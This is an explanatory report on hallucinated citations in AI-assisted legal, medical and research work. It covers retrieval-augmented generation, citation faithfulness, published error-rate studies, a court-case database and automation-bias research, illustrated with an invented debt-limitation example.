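# Keeping original evidence in view when professionals review AI-assisted analysis

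## How AI is used on professional documents, and the errors it makes

Lawyers, auditors, doctors and research analysts spend much of their working time reading documents and explaining their contents to others. Since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, they have given a growing share of that reading to software built on large language models. The software searches case law, sorts email archives, extracts dates and amounts from files, and drafts analysis that uses them. The professional who signs the finished work is still responsible for it, and can only answer for it honestly if they can go back to the original evidence, meaning the contract, bank record or judgment itself rather than a later description of it.

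AI use is now common among lawyers, though its exact extent is unknown. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) cites a survey in which the share of legal professionals using generative AI rose from 14% in 2024 to 26% in 2025. It also cites a later survey that put organisation-wide use at roughly 40% in 2026, but this figure does not continue the earlier trend because the first survey measured individual use. *Designing Human-AI System for Legal Research* (Guan, Zou and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 survey in which 68% of law firms used AI legal tools every week, a figure that probably reflects a broader definition of an AI tool. Williams also cites a sample of 1,600 US federal civil complaints in which the share of text that a detector flagged as AI-written rose from about 1% in 2023 to about 18% in 2026. Of 112 federal judges who answered a recent survey, more than 60% used at least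 one AI tool, and 30% used AI for legal research.

### What a language model does with a document

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its developers train it on an enormous amount of writing so that it can calculate which word fragment is likely to come next. It adds that fragment and repeats the calculation until the reply is complete. When it is given a contract and a question, it produces text that looks like an answer and is often correct. But the basic procedure does not include looking anything up. *New sources of inaccuracy*, a study of AI errors in public communication, concludes that hallucinations, meaning output that the model has invented or that its stated source does not support, will persist as long as this mechanism remains at the core. Legal citations are easy to invent because they all look alike and an AI only has to follow the template, as the French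 lawyer and data scientist Damien Charlotin explains in The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026).

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) searches a database of documents before the model writes its answer. The software converts the user's question into an embedding, a list of numbers that roughly captures its meaning, and fetches the documents whose embeddings match it most closely. The model then composes its reply from the question and the fetched text. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, describe answering without retrieval as a closed-book setting and answering with it as an open-book one. A model asked to date an obscure judgment can read the year in the fetched text, whereas without retrieval it might produce a year that only sounds right.

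Retrieving source passages helps, but it does not guarantee that the answer follows them or that they were the right ones. Most retrieval systems match on similarity of text, which is a poor guide to relevance in law. A passage can fit the question perfectly but come from the wrong state, or from a decision that a higher court has since overruled. Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI, LexisNexis's research assistant, for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who never existed. It returned a real case, *Luther v. Locke*, by a different judge. The search probably picked it up because the plaintiff's name was Luther.

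A model can also write a wrong answer from good source material. Its training data may contain far more text about a general rule than about the exception in the retrieved passage, and it may then state the general rule. It may also take a rule that is no longer law from a case that is still valid. In another test, Lexis+ AI applied the "undue burden" standard for abortion laws, which the US Supreme Court had discarded in 2022. It cited a real decision that did describe the old standard. No court had overturned that decision, and LexisNexis's own validity marker for it was positive.

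LexisNexis was at that time advertising "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". This was true in the narrow sense that the links opened real documents, but a citation supports a claim only if the cited passage, read in context, establishes it. Charlotin later compared legal technology vendors' past and present marketing and found that most had overclaimed and eventually backtracked, at least implicitly, according to beSpacific's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* (2026).

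### Research, review and extraction

Professionals may use the same chat window for legal research, document review and extracting facts from a file, so they can easily forget that AI makes different errors in each task and that each needs different checks.

Legal research aims to establish what the law is, and the relevant material keeps growing as courts issue new decisions. Guan and colleagues studied how five Chinese practitioners search for precedents and found that they moved back and forth between search terms, candidate cases and notes, because one case suggests terms for the next search. Junior lawyers did most of the searching, and senior lawyers, clients and sometimes judges then relied on their reports. The sample was small and recruited through one lawyer's contacts, but this division of labour is hardly unique to China, and it means that an early mistake can reach everyone who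 relies on the report. Whoever checks the research has to ask whether each authority exists, whether the court held what the answer attributes to it, whether it still governs, and what the search missed.

In document review, a company in a lawsuit may have to sort through several hundred thousand emails to find those relevant to the dispute and hold back those protected by legal privilege. In technology-assisted review (TAR), software ranks or classifies the collection from examples that human reviewers have coded. Because the collection is fixed, a reviewer can check the result without rereading everything, by drawing samples to estimate recall (the share of relevant documents that the process found) and precision (the share of found documents that are relevant). Williams points out that this reasoning does not apply to a generated memo, which is a single piece of writing and not a draw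 from a known population. A reviewer who finds no errors in one memo learns little about the errors in the next.

Extraction and summary concern a single file, such as a loan agreement, a patient's record or a year's accounts. The answer has to be faithful to the file, whether or not the file is accurate. Unlike a legal researcher, the reviewer can, in principle, read all of the source material. But files can be inconsistent, so an answer that matches one page may conflict with another.

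### Wrong statements and missing ones

Williams distinguishes two kinds of error in AI-assisted drafting. An error of commission is a wrong statement in the output, which a reviewer can test. For example, Westlaw's research tool gave Magesh and colleagues a paragraph of the Federal Rules of Bankruptcy Procedure stating that deadlines are jurisdictional. A reviewer can check the rules and see that they contain no such paragraph. AI tools invent much more than case names. *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026), by the law firm Dechert, reports that a Mississippi federal judge's order, which an appeals court criticised in October 2026, contained invented legislative text and declarations by people who do not exist.

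An AI output makes an error of omission when it leaves out something material. Williams cites a New York judge who sees a major problem in AI-generated filings that ignore controlling decisions of the state's Appellate Division. Every sentence in such a filing may be accurate, and nothing in it indicates the missing decision, so a reviewer who checks it sentence by sentence will not find the gap. Williams concludes that the only way to find an omission is to redo the work the tool was meant to do. That seems about right for legal research but somewhat too strong for a single file, because a reviewer can search the pages for every date or amount that matters without repeating the whole analysis.

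One short answer can contain both kinds of error. In an invented example, a creditor sues for a debt on 2 June 2025, and the time limit is four years from the debtor's last payment. In the complaint, on page 2 of the file, the creditor alleges that the last payment was made on 14 March 2022. The account statement on page 31 shows that payment on 14 March 2021. The debtor's lawyer asks an AI tool whether the creditor sued in time. The tool answers "in time" and quotes page 2 word for word.

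The arithmetic is simple. Four years from 14 March 2022 end on 14 March 2026, which would leave the creditor more than nine months to spare. Four years from 14 March 2021 end on 14 March 2025, and the creditor was 80 days late. A complaint contains one side's allegations, while the statement is the record of what the debtor paid. So the quotation is real and the answer is wrong. (An account statement can be mistaken too, but then the right answer would have been that the file contains two dates.)

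The answer "in time" is an error of commission. A lawyer who follows the citation to page 2 will find exactly the words that the tool quoted, but the answer omits the document that refutes it. A RAG system could make this error because a question about a last payment matches the complaint's sentence about a last payment more closely than it matches a row of figures preceded by a date on page 31.

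### Measured error rates

The hallucination rates that lawyers quote most often are now out of date. They come from *Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl, Magesh and colleagues, 2024), which tested general-purpose models, without a legal database, on questions about US federal cases. Magesh and colleagues give the rates as 58% to 82% on average, while *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) gives a range from 58% for GPT-4 to 88% for Llama 2.

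Magesh and colleagues tested commercial legal AI tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters on 202 queries, which they registered in advance so that nobody could pick questions to suit the result. They reviewed the answers by hand and counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained anything false or cited a source that did not support it. The tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries, less often than GPT-4 on its own. Lexis+ AI was the most accurate, with 65% of its answers correct. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research was accurate on 42% of queries and hallucinated nearly twice as often as the other legal tools. Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete answers to more than 60% of queries.

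About a third of the queries depended on differences between jurisdictions or changes in the law, and another tenth contained a false premise, so the test was probably harder than an ordinary day's research. It also covered products from early 2024, and LexisNexis had released a second version by June of that year. But the scoring was lenient in one respect, because accurate answers counted as correct even if they did not fully address the question.

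In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) report the newest rates for invented citations. They gave the same 92 drafting prompts to eight generations of ChatGPT models, each the default for free users in its day, and looked up more than 8,000 case citations in Westlaw and a free database of court opinions. A citation failed if it matched no real case or if the case name and the reference belonged to different cases. The failure rate fell from around 25% for GPT-3.5 to 1.23% for the best GPT-4o release, from mid-2024, but rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1, from late 2025.

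The difference between 6.57% and 17% does not show that the problem has shrunk, because Liu and colleagues counted citations and Magesh and colleagues counted whole answers. If a brief contains ten citations, each with an independent 6.57% chance of being false, the chance of at least one false citation is 1 − (1 − 0.0657)¹⁰, or about 49%. Real errors probably cluster in some briefs, so the true figure may well be lower, but it will be a good deal higher than 6.57%. The 6.57% rate is also a minimum, because the measure counts a real case as valid even if the brief cites it for something the court never held, and it would also count a correct quotation from page 2 as valid. Checking has also become more laborious, because the newer models put more citations into each document and draw them from less famous cases.

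*Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) tests how models behave when the right authority is missing. Each test item was a passage from a US court opinion with a blank where the court had stated the holding of a cited case, followed by several candidate holdings and the option "none of these". In 1,670 items, Demir replaced the true holding with a similar one, so "none of these" was correct. Six generative models still picked a holding in 38% (Gemini 3.8 Flash, a current model) to 86% (GPT-4o-mini, an old one) of those items. These are mostly small, cheap models, which Demir ran at their lowest reasoning settings, and choosing from a list is different from drafting, so the numbers do not apply to a flagship system at full effort. The results are still relevant to RAG, because a model faces much the same choice when the search fails to fetch the governing case, and it will often use the closest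 match available.

Williams complains more generally that this literature measures how often particular tools fail at one moment, but not how serious the failures are or how likely a reviewer is to notice them. A signatory deciding how closely to check a memo would need all of this information.

### The Charlotin database

Many discussions of the problem start from a count of court cases. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* lists decisions from around the world in which a court or tribunal found, or at least implied, that a party had relied on hallucinated material. The best-known early entry is *Mata v. Avianca* (June 2023), in which a New York federal judge penalised two lawyers and their firm over court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. The list had 1,455 cases on 17 May 2026 and 2,184 on 10 October, according to the legal data company Vaquill (2026). Demir counted 2,203 later that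 month. The highest published figure, "over 2293" in Williams, is undated.

The list shows that the problem is widespread and not confined to amateurs. Demir found that in 933 of the 2,203 matters, a party had cited a real authority for something it does not support, an error that a search for nonexistent cases will miss. Of the 1,492 American entries in October, Vaquill attributed 885 to people representing themselves and 587 to lawyers. Most entries do not identify the AI tool. Only 117 of the lawyers' entries do; about 57 of these list ChatGPT, and roughly 30 to 40 list a product sold to lawyers.

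The list cannot show how often AI causes errors in filings, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers and litigants prepared with AI. It also includes a case only if someone noticed the error, a court wrote about it and the decision reached Charlotin. Comparisons between groups have the same problem. Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society analyzed 114 cases from the database and found in October 2025 that 90% of the law firms involved were solo practices or small firms. But most American law firms are small, so the figure alone does not show that small firms err more often. The share of plaintiffs without a lawyer has also changed. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) found that 11.33% of plaintiffs in US federal civil cases represented themselves before generative AI became widespread, and 16.94% did after.

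Even the direction of the trend is debatable. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) describes the problem as accelerating, citing 574 American cases in the database from the first half of 2026, against 526 from all of 2025. Keckley (2026), in *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations*, reports that cases worldwide fell in the second and third quarters of 2026. Both can be true if the first quarter was the peak. The counts for recent quarters are also probably too low, because decisions take time to surface.

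The more serious limitation is that a court can only write about what it sees. If the debtor's lawyer accepts that the creditor sued "in time" and never raises the time limit, the client pays a debt even though the creditor sued 80 days too late. The judge has no false citation to find in the court file.

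## What makes a source visible and usable to the reviewer

The debtor's lawyer in the example followed a citation to page 2 and found the quoted words there, yet the answer was wrong. "Citing a source" can mean anything from naming a document to opening the right page, and the errors a reviewer can catch depend on which the tool does. A source is more visible the more easily the reviewer can see the original words and their surrounding text. Visibility rises in five steps: a named document, a page reference, a quoted passage, a quoted passage that software has matched word for word to the original, and that passage highlighted on the original page with the surrounding text in view.

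The claim in the table is that the debtor last paid on 14 March 2022. A patient reviewer given only the document's name could find a wrong date by reading the whole document, so the table shows only what a reviewer can detect from the citation itself or from the one page it leads to.

| What the tool shows | What the reviewer can now detect | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| "The complaint" | A document that is not in the file | Whether the complaint gives any payment date |
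| "The complaint, page 2" | A page with no payment date, or a different one | Which words the tool relied on |
| A sentence in quotation marks | A claim that goes further than the quotation | A quotation that the tool altered or invented |
| The same sentence, matched to the file by software | A changed digit or an invented sentence | The text before and after it |
| The sentence highlighted on page 2 | That it is only the creditor's allegation | The earlier date on page 31 |

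In the debt file, even the highlighted page is not enough, because nothing on page 2 refers to the account statement. A lawyer who notices that the sentence is an allegation might look for the payment record, but the tool helps with that only if it also shows page 31.

Products differ a good deal in how precisely they point to a source. *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum* (Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin, 2024) reports that in 2024 Perplexity, SearchGPT and YouChat cited entire sources, while Google Gemini pointed users to particular sentences. The Default Assistant, a research tool for checking debt-collection cases, highlights short quotations and tables in the original PDF (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026, *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*).

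### Support and faithfulness

People often fail to distinguish four properties of a citation: the source exists, the quotation is accurate, the passage supports the claim, and the model drew on the passage. In the debt file, the complaint exists, the quotation is accurate, and the model probably drew on page 2. But page 2 does not support the answer "in time", because it is only an allegation.

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation faithful if the model retrieved the document, the document supports the statement, and the document had a causal effect on the statement. A model may know from its training that Berlin is the capital of Germany, write that down, and then look for a document to cite. If it picks one that names the capital, the citation is correct but unfaithful, and a reader cannot tell it from a faithful one.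 If it picks one about Berlin's nightlife because the word "Berlin" appears there, the citation is wrong as well. Wallat and colleagues call this habit post-rationalisation. (Other researchers use "faithfulness" to mean support, so it is worth checking the definition before comparing figures.)

Wallat and colleagues found that up to 57% of citations were post-rationalised. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the experiment with better controls. They gave a model five retrieved passages and a question, copied four words of its answer into a passage it had not cited, and asked again. When asked who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, the model first cited an article about Heath Ledger. After the change, it gave the same answer but cited the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model switched to citing the altered passage for 9% to 15%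 of claims on three Wikipedia-based question sets, and for 3% on a set drawn from the wider web. Three search agents that other developers had trained from the same model by rewarding correct answers did no better.

The controls made a large difference in one version of the test, where Khan and Bhuyan planted the words in a passage that the model already cited for another sentence. The model had cited that passage in every case before the change and cited it in 79% to 90% of cases afterward, so the high rate alone doesn't show that the planted words attracted citations. Wallat and colleagues had no such control, so their figure of 57% may be too high, although they also tested a different and much larger model. Khan and Bhuyan's models are very small by current standards. Their rates also measure how easily planted words can move a citation, which is not exactly the share of ordinary citations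 that are unfaithful. But a legal file naturally contains many passages with matching words, because complaints, declarations and letters repeat each other's phrases.

For a signatory, it matters more that a cited source supports the claim than that the model used the source to reach it. If page 31 shows a payment on 14 March 2021, the lawyer can rely on that page even if the model guessed the date and found the page afterwards. Wallat and colleagues argue that legal and medical documents are often too complex for a simple check of support, so users also need to know whether the model used them. Reviewers cannot observe what a model relied on, but they can respond to this reasonable concern by reading more of the document.

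### Citation precision and recall

Researchers usually score citations on precision and recall. Citation precision is the share of citations that support their claims. Citation recall is the share of claims needing a source that have one that fully supports them. Recall in document review is a different measure.

Suppose the tool gives the debtor's lawyer this answer: "The creditor sued on 2 June 2025 [page 1]. The complaint gives 14 March 2022 as the date of the last payment [page 2]. The time limit is four years from the last payment. The creditor therefore sued in time [page 2]."

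The answer has three citations. Page 1 supports the filing date and page 2 supports the statement about what the complaint alleges, but page 2 does not establish that the creditor sued in time, so precision is 2/3, or 67%. Two of the answer's four claims have full support, so recall is 2/4, or 50%. If the tool deleted its last citation, precision would rise to 100% and recall would stay at 50%, without improving the answer.

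The scores also depend on how strict the grader is. In *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), a paper on training AI research agents, the grader accepts a citation if the cited text supports some key points of the statement. Page 2 would probably pass that test for "sued in time" because it supplies a payment date, so precision would be 100% without any deletion.

Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025), in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, define recall as the share of the correct sources that the answer cites. If an expert had listed pages 1, 2 and 31 as the correct sources, the tool's answer would score 2/3 because it leaves out page 31. But someone has to find page 31 before it can be listed. A score that compares the answer only with its own citations would not reflect the omission.

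### Three ways of producing citations

Most chatbots that search documents write text and citations together. The software numbers the retrieved passages. The model then writes a sentence followed by a marker such as "[2]", which it predicts the same way it predicts any other word. Unless the developer adds a separate check, nothing ensures that passage 2 supports the sentence.

A tool can instead add citations after the model has written a complete draft. The software takes each sentence, searches for a passage that matches it, and attaches a citation or revises the sentence. Wallat and colleagues call such citations unfaithful by design, because a passage found after the draft cannot have shaped it. The search also starts from what the draft states. If the draft gives 2022 as the year of the last payment, page 2 will match it better than page 31.

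The remaining option is to select passages before writing. *Attribute First, then Generate* (Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) does this in three steps. The model selects the relevant stretches of text, groups them into clusters that could each make one sentence, and then writes the sentences one at a time, each from its own cluster. The selected text automatically becomes the citation.

The Default Assistant applies this method to real court files, which average about 55 pages. Its software converts each PDF to text, splits the text by page, and retrieves the four or ten pages that best match a legal requirement. A language model extracts the quotations and tables needed to assess the requirement. The software then looks for each extract in the original, replaces the model's version with text copied directly from the file, and discards anything it cannot find. The model then writes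 its recommendation using the remaining extracts. This process should keep out invented quotations, but it also leaves out any page that the search missed. The developers report that such misses were rare in the 20 cases they used to build the tool.

### How the methods compare

Slobodkin and colleagues compared having a model select passages before writing with having it write text and citations together. For question answering, human raters found full support for 94.4% of sentences when the model selected first and 87.6% when it did not. For summaries, selecting first did worse, at 79.9% against 89.3%. The comparison is a little unfair to selection because the other method cited whole documents, which contain more text that could support a sentence. With the short extracts, checking took 35 seconds instead of 59 for answers, and 22 instead of 47 for summaries.

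The 2024 study by Worledge and colleagues suggests why tools do not just quote their sources. The study tested systems ranging from lists of extracts to freely written answers. As the answers moved further from the original wording, people rated them up to 200% more useful. But the share of properly cited sentences fell by as much as half, and checking the citations took up to three times as long.

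Researchers disagree about whether to add citations after an answer is written. Saxena and colleagues recommend doing so for high-stakes work. In their human evaluation, evidence backed every claim in 78% of answers with citations added afterwards and 69% of those with citations written alongside the text. *On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models* (2024) found that adding citations afterwards helped only models that cited badly, and lowered both precision and recall for models that already cited well. The findings probably differ partly because this study matched sentences to sources by counting shared words, while some of Saxena and colleagues' methods retrieved evidence and verified it. Both teams mainly tested small models, so neither result shows whether adding citations afterwards would help a current flagship model.

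Repairing citations after an answer is written can also lower recall. In *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026), three repair methods removed weak claims or gave them new citations. Citation precision rose from about 70% to between 75% and 77%, but recall fell from 39% to between 27% and 30%. In a separate analysis, the search found only 43.2% of the papers that the answer should have cited, and the model cited 91% to 93% of those found, giving recall of about 40%. The search accounted for most of the loss, since a model that cited everything it received would still have reached only 43.2%.

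### The newest measurements

Worledge and colleagues' 2024 study cites an early benchmark from *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023), in which 74.5% of citations were accurate and 51.5% of the sentences that needed a citation had correct support. Newer figures vary widely with the test. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports citation accuracy from 78% for OpenAI Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search on one benchmark, but a top score of only 65% for citation quality on another. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) tested research reports from 14 models and found that their links usually worked and led to relevant pages, but every provider scored lowest on factual accuracy, which fell further when the models searched more.

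The most detailed recent test is *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), in which 14 models answered 222 medical questions and were told to attach a word-for-word quotation from a clinical guideline to every claim. The researchers checked whether each claim had a quotation, whether the quotation was really in the guideline, and whether it supported the whole claim. Claude Opus 5 supplied genuine quotations for 98.0% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1% of them, compared with 75.6% for GPT-5.4 and 78.3% for GPT-5 mini, the best model on this measure.

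In most failures, the claim contained a detail that the quotation lacked. One answer recommended low-dose aspirin from the twelfth week of pregnancy, but the aspirin recommendation it quoted had no starting date. Less often, a model overstated the strength of a recommendation or applied a statement about one group of patients to everyone. A lawyer would face the same problem if a tool wrote that the debtor paid $200 on 14 March 2022 but quoted a sentence containing only the date.

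The claims outside the 37.1% were not necessarily false, and many lacked support because the model quoted too little. When another model searched the guideline sections that Claude Opus 5 had read, it found enough evidence to raise the supported share to 85.1%. Telling models to support every point improved most of them but did not close the gap. An AI judge did the grading, though it agreed closely with two human raters on a sample of 70 cases. The conditions were also favourable, because Zhang and colleagues wrote every question from a guideline that contained the answer, whereas a lawyer asking about an unfamiliar file can't be sure the answer is there.

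### Scans, tables, cropped passages and old versions

Many original documents are scans. Optical character recognition (OCR) converts the image into text, and the search and the quotation check use that text. If OCR reads 2021 as 2024 on page 31, a quotation with the wrong year will match the converted text. The reviewer can only discover the mistake by looking at the image of the page. If OCR cannot read page 31 at all, the search will not find anything on that page.

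Matching software also has to tolerate harmless differences such as extra spaces, but if it tolerates too much, it could treat two different years as a match. The Default Assistant avoids this problem by displaying the text from the file instead of the model's wording.

A table cell often means nothing without its heading. A date on an account statement, for example, may be the day the debtor paid or the day the bank printed the page. If software cuts the document into pieces of fixed length, the row can end up in one piece and the heading in another. The Default Assistant's developers split files at page boundaries to keep tables and their headings together, and chose an OCR service that preserves the layout. A table that continues onto a second page can still lose its headings.

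A short quotation can leave out words that matter. Slobodkin and colleagues examined 109 sentences that human raters had marked as unsupported. About 42% had partial support, and the missing details were often in the same sentence of the source or the next one. Nearby text can also weaken a claim. If the complaint's next sentence says that the creditor makes the allegation "on information and belief", the creditor is not claiming first-hand knowledge of the payment. An exact quotation saves the reviewer from checking a paraphrase, as Worledge and colleagues noted in 2024, but the reviewer still has to check the context.

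The cited document may also be out of date. If a creditor files an amended complaint with a different payment date, a tool can still quote the original complaint word for word, even though the amended one has replaced it. Zhang and colleagues make the same point about medical guidelines.

Legal publishers sell tools that address this problem for case law and statutes. Thomson Reuters says its CoCounsel Legal product flags cases that courts have overruled in part, warns of proposed amendments to statutes, and keeps a ledger of the sources the AI read. *If You Can't Verify It, You Can't Sign It* (Colbert, 2026), written for the company, describes these features but gives no error rates. A ledger can usefully show that the software opened a case, but not that the case supports the claim. Validity flags also have limits, as the earlier example of the discarded abortion standard showed.

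### Unearned credibility

Citations can make an answer more convincing without making it more accurate. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 5,151 people in which showing sources or confidence ratings had a small effect on how they judged a chatbot's answer before they knew whether it was correct. Interviewees valued sources but found checking them laborious. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports that physicians were much more likely to give up a correct answer when a citation appeared to support the AI's wrong one.

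Better visibility can make this worse, because a highlighted sentence on the original page is more persuasive than a vague reference to "the complaint", yet in the debt file it leads to the same wrong answer.

Design can remove some of the unearned credibility. Software can check that a document exists and that a quotation matches it, and can place the claim beside the passage so that a person can judge whether the passage supports it. It can also show the evidence before the answer. *VArify* (Lee, Lam and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for food scientists that does this and lets them check separately whether the answer follows from the retrieved evidence, whether the software retrieved the right evidence, and whether the underlying data are correct. For the debt file, the lawyer would check whether "in time" follows from page 2, whether the search should have found page 31, and whether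 the account statement is accurate.

Showing users what a tool searched for can reveal a gap. When someone asked an earlier version of the food-science tool why spinach is good for gout, its table of recognised terms included gout but not spinach. A user who noticed this would know that the tool had never looked up spinach. But Lee and colleagues also found that users cannot verify information missing from both the search results and their own knowledge. A lawyer who has not read page 31 has the same problem if the tool has not retrieved it.

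The Default Assistant partly solves this problem. For cases brought by companies that buy debts, California law requires the complaint to state the date of the last payment and a sworn declaration to contain evidence of it. The tool checks the two requirements separately, so a date that appears only in the complaint is not enough. A tool that treated the debt file this way would have to cite a payment record, such as page 31, or report that it had found none. This works because lawyers specified in advance what evidence each claim needs. They can hardly do that for an open question, such as whether the debtor has any defence.

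## Automation bias: why reviewers accept wrong answers, and what reduces it

Showing page 31 to the debtor's lawyer helps only if the lawyer reads it and believes it over the tool's answer. Reviewers often fail to do this even when the contrary evidence is in front of them. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system's output, or its failure to flag a problem, instead of checking for oneself. Psychologists began to study it in the 1990s, as airlines automated more cockpit work. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, who tested pilots of highly automated aircraft, describe it as letting automated cues replace an active search for information.

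In this research, "commission" and "omission" refer to the person's mistake, not the machine's. A lawyer who accepts the tool's wrong answer that a claim is in time, and so drops the time-limit defence, makes an error of commission. A lawyer who never considers the time limit because the tool left it off its list of issues makes an error of omission.

### What counts as automation bias

Complacency is a failure to monitor, as when a pilot stops looking at the gauges because the autopilot has never failed. Automation bias also covers a pilot who looks at a gauge, sees a normal reading and still acts on a false alarm. Anchoring is the influence of the first number or opinion a person sees, and a junior colleague's draft can cause it as easily as a computer's.

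Williams points out that trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour, so one can occur without the other. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that people who reported more willingness to rely on an AI system followed its advice more often. But the correlation was only 0.425, so their answers accounted for about 18% of the variation in how often they followed the advice. A law firm that asks its staff whether they trust a tool will learn little about whether they check its output.

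Reviewers can accept a wrong answer without being biased. If a tool is right 999 times in 1,000 and checking one answer takes a day, a sensible person will sometimes accept a false one. A better test of bias is whether people do worse with the tool than they would without it on the same item.

### The founding experiments

*Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA on her research with Mosier, describes an experiment that made this comparison. Eighty students flew simulated flights on a desktop computer. They used a joystick to follow a moving target and pressed buttons when their aircraft passed a point on a map or a gauge entered its red zone. Half also had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The experimenters told them that the aid could be wrong but the gauges and the map were always accurate.

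The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six, or 41%, while students without it missed 0.18, or 3%. The aid gave a wrong instruction on six other events. Students followed an average of 3.92 of these instructions, or 65%, although the correct reading was on the same screen. Only one student followed none, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

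The students estimated on average that the aid's instructions were right 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%, so an inflated opinion of the aid does not explain this. Students who said that the aid let them hand over responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds. Students still did better overall with the aid, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events with it and 84 without it. An employer who looked only at the totals would reasonably keep the aid and might never notice the new kind of mistake it introduced.

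Students working for course credit differ from lawyers, but their results may understate how often lawyers skip checks. The students could check a gauge at a glance, whereas checking what a case decided can take half an hour, so lawyers are probably more tempted to skip it.

Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey argued in a 2010 review that complacency and automation bias both depend on attention. People with several things to do move their attention away from the task that a machine seems to be handling. This fits Skitka's experiment, where students also had a continuous joystick task. However, the aid did not significantly improve their steering, so any attention they saved had no visible benefit there. Parasuraman and Manzey also allow for people who look at the right instrument without taking in what it shows. A record that a reviewer opened page 31 is therefore weak evidence that the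 reviewer compared that page with the answer.

### Two rates of appropriate reliance

Appropriate reliance means accepting AI output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, so measuring it takes two rates. In many experiments, a person answers a question, sees the AI's answer and then gives a final one. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) counts only the items on which the person and the AI first disagreed and one of them was right:

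- Relative AI reliance is the share of cases with a wrong first answer and correct advice in which the person adopted the advice.
- Relative self-reliance is the share of cases with a correct first answer and wrong advice in which the person kept the first answer.

In this invented example, a lawyer dates 100 payments from a set of files, sees the tool's dates, and then decides.

| Lawyer's first date | Tool's date | Cases | Final date right | Final date wrong |
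|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 65 | 65 | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | 20 | 15 | 5 |
| Right | Wrong | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| Wrong | Wrong (the same date) | 5 | 0 | 5 |

Relative AI reliance is 15/20, or 75%, and relative self-reliance is 4/10, or 40%. The lawyer got 75 dates right alone and 84 with the tool, but the tool alone got 85 right. A lawyer who copied every date would therefore have scored one point higher, with a relative self-reliance of zero. This makes overall accuracy a poor measure of someone whose job is to catch the tool's mistakes.

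The catch rate, the share of all wrong outputs that the reviewer rejects, is even lower. The lawyer rejected four of the tool's 15 wrong dates, or 27%. Relative self-reliance leaves out the five cases in which the lawyer and the tool made the same mistake. This could happen in the debt file, where a hurried lawyer and a search tool might both stop at page 2.

Researchers have not settled on one measure of appropriate reliance. According to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), some add the two rates together, some take their ratio and others report them separately. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) finds little research on whether the measures hold up across different fields. It also shows that some measures count cases where the person and the AI are both right from the start as appropriate reliance, while others leave them out. A study that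 counts these cases can report a high score largely because most of its questions were easy.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) shows how a combined score can improve even when people don't reject more wrong advice. Adding written explanations to AI advice raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But when the advice was wrong, people overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, which was not a significant difference. The explanations made people follow the advice somewhat more whether it was right or wrong, which raised the score, presumably because most of the advice was right.

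### When people bother to check

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people who accept wrong answers are often choosing how much effort to spend. A person can do the task alone, verify the AI's answer, or accept it without checking, which takes almost no effort. An explanation does not make verifying more attractive if verifying still takes as much work as doing the whole task.

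In one study, participants solved mazes that had four possible exits. An AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants saw only the suggestion, and others also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the route went through a wall. In small and medium mazes, the highlighting made no notable difference to how often people accepted wrong suggestions. In the largest mazes, where finding the exit without help was hard, people accepted fewer wrong suggestions when they saw the route. Further experiments found that people also accepted fewer when the explanation was easier to follow and when a correct answer paid more.

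The same reasoning applies to documents. A quotation from a two-page letter saves hardly any work, because the reviewer could read the letter in the same time, but a precise pointer into a 300-page file saves a great deal. Easier checks probably lead people to check more often, but they only catch errors that the check can expose. The quotation from page 2 of the debt file is not visibly wrong in the way that a maze route crossing a wall is.

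Effort also affects checking in ordinary chatbot use. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, analysed 489,283 chatbot answers together with the user's next message. When users replied to a checkable claim or recommendation, 28.7% of the replies questioned or disputed it. About 32% of these answers appealed to research, reports, experts or another outside authority, but only 1.33% contained a written web address, so checking often meant starting a search from scratch. The 28.7% does not measure how often users caught errors, because Biswas and Lin did not know which answers were wrong and could not see checks that users made elsewhere. It also includes users who merely asked the chatbot whether it was sure.

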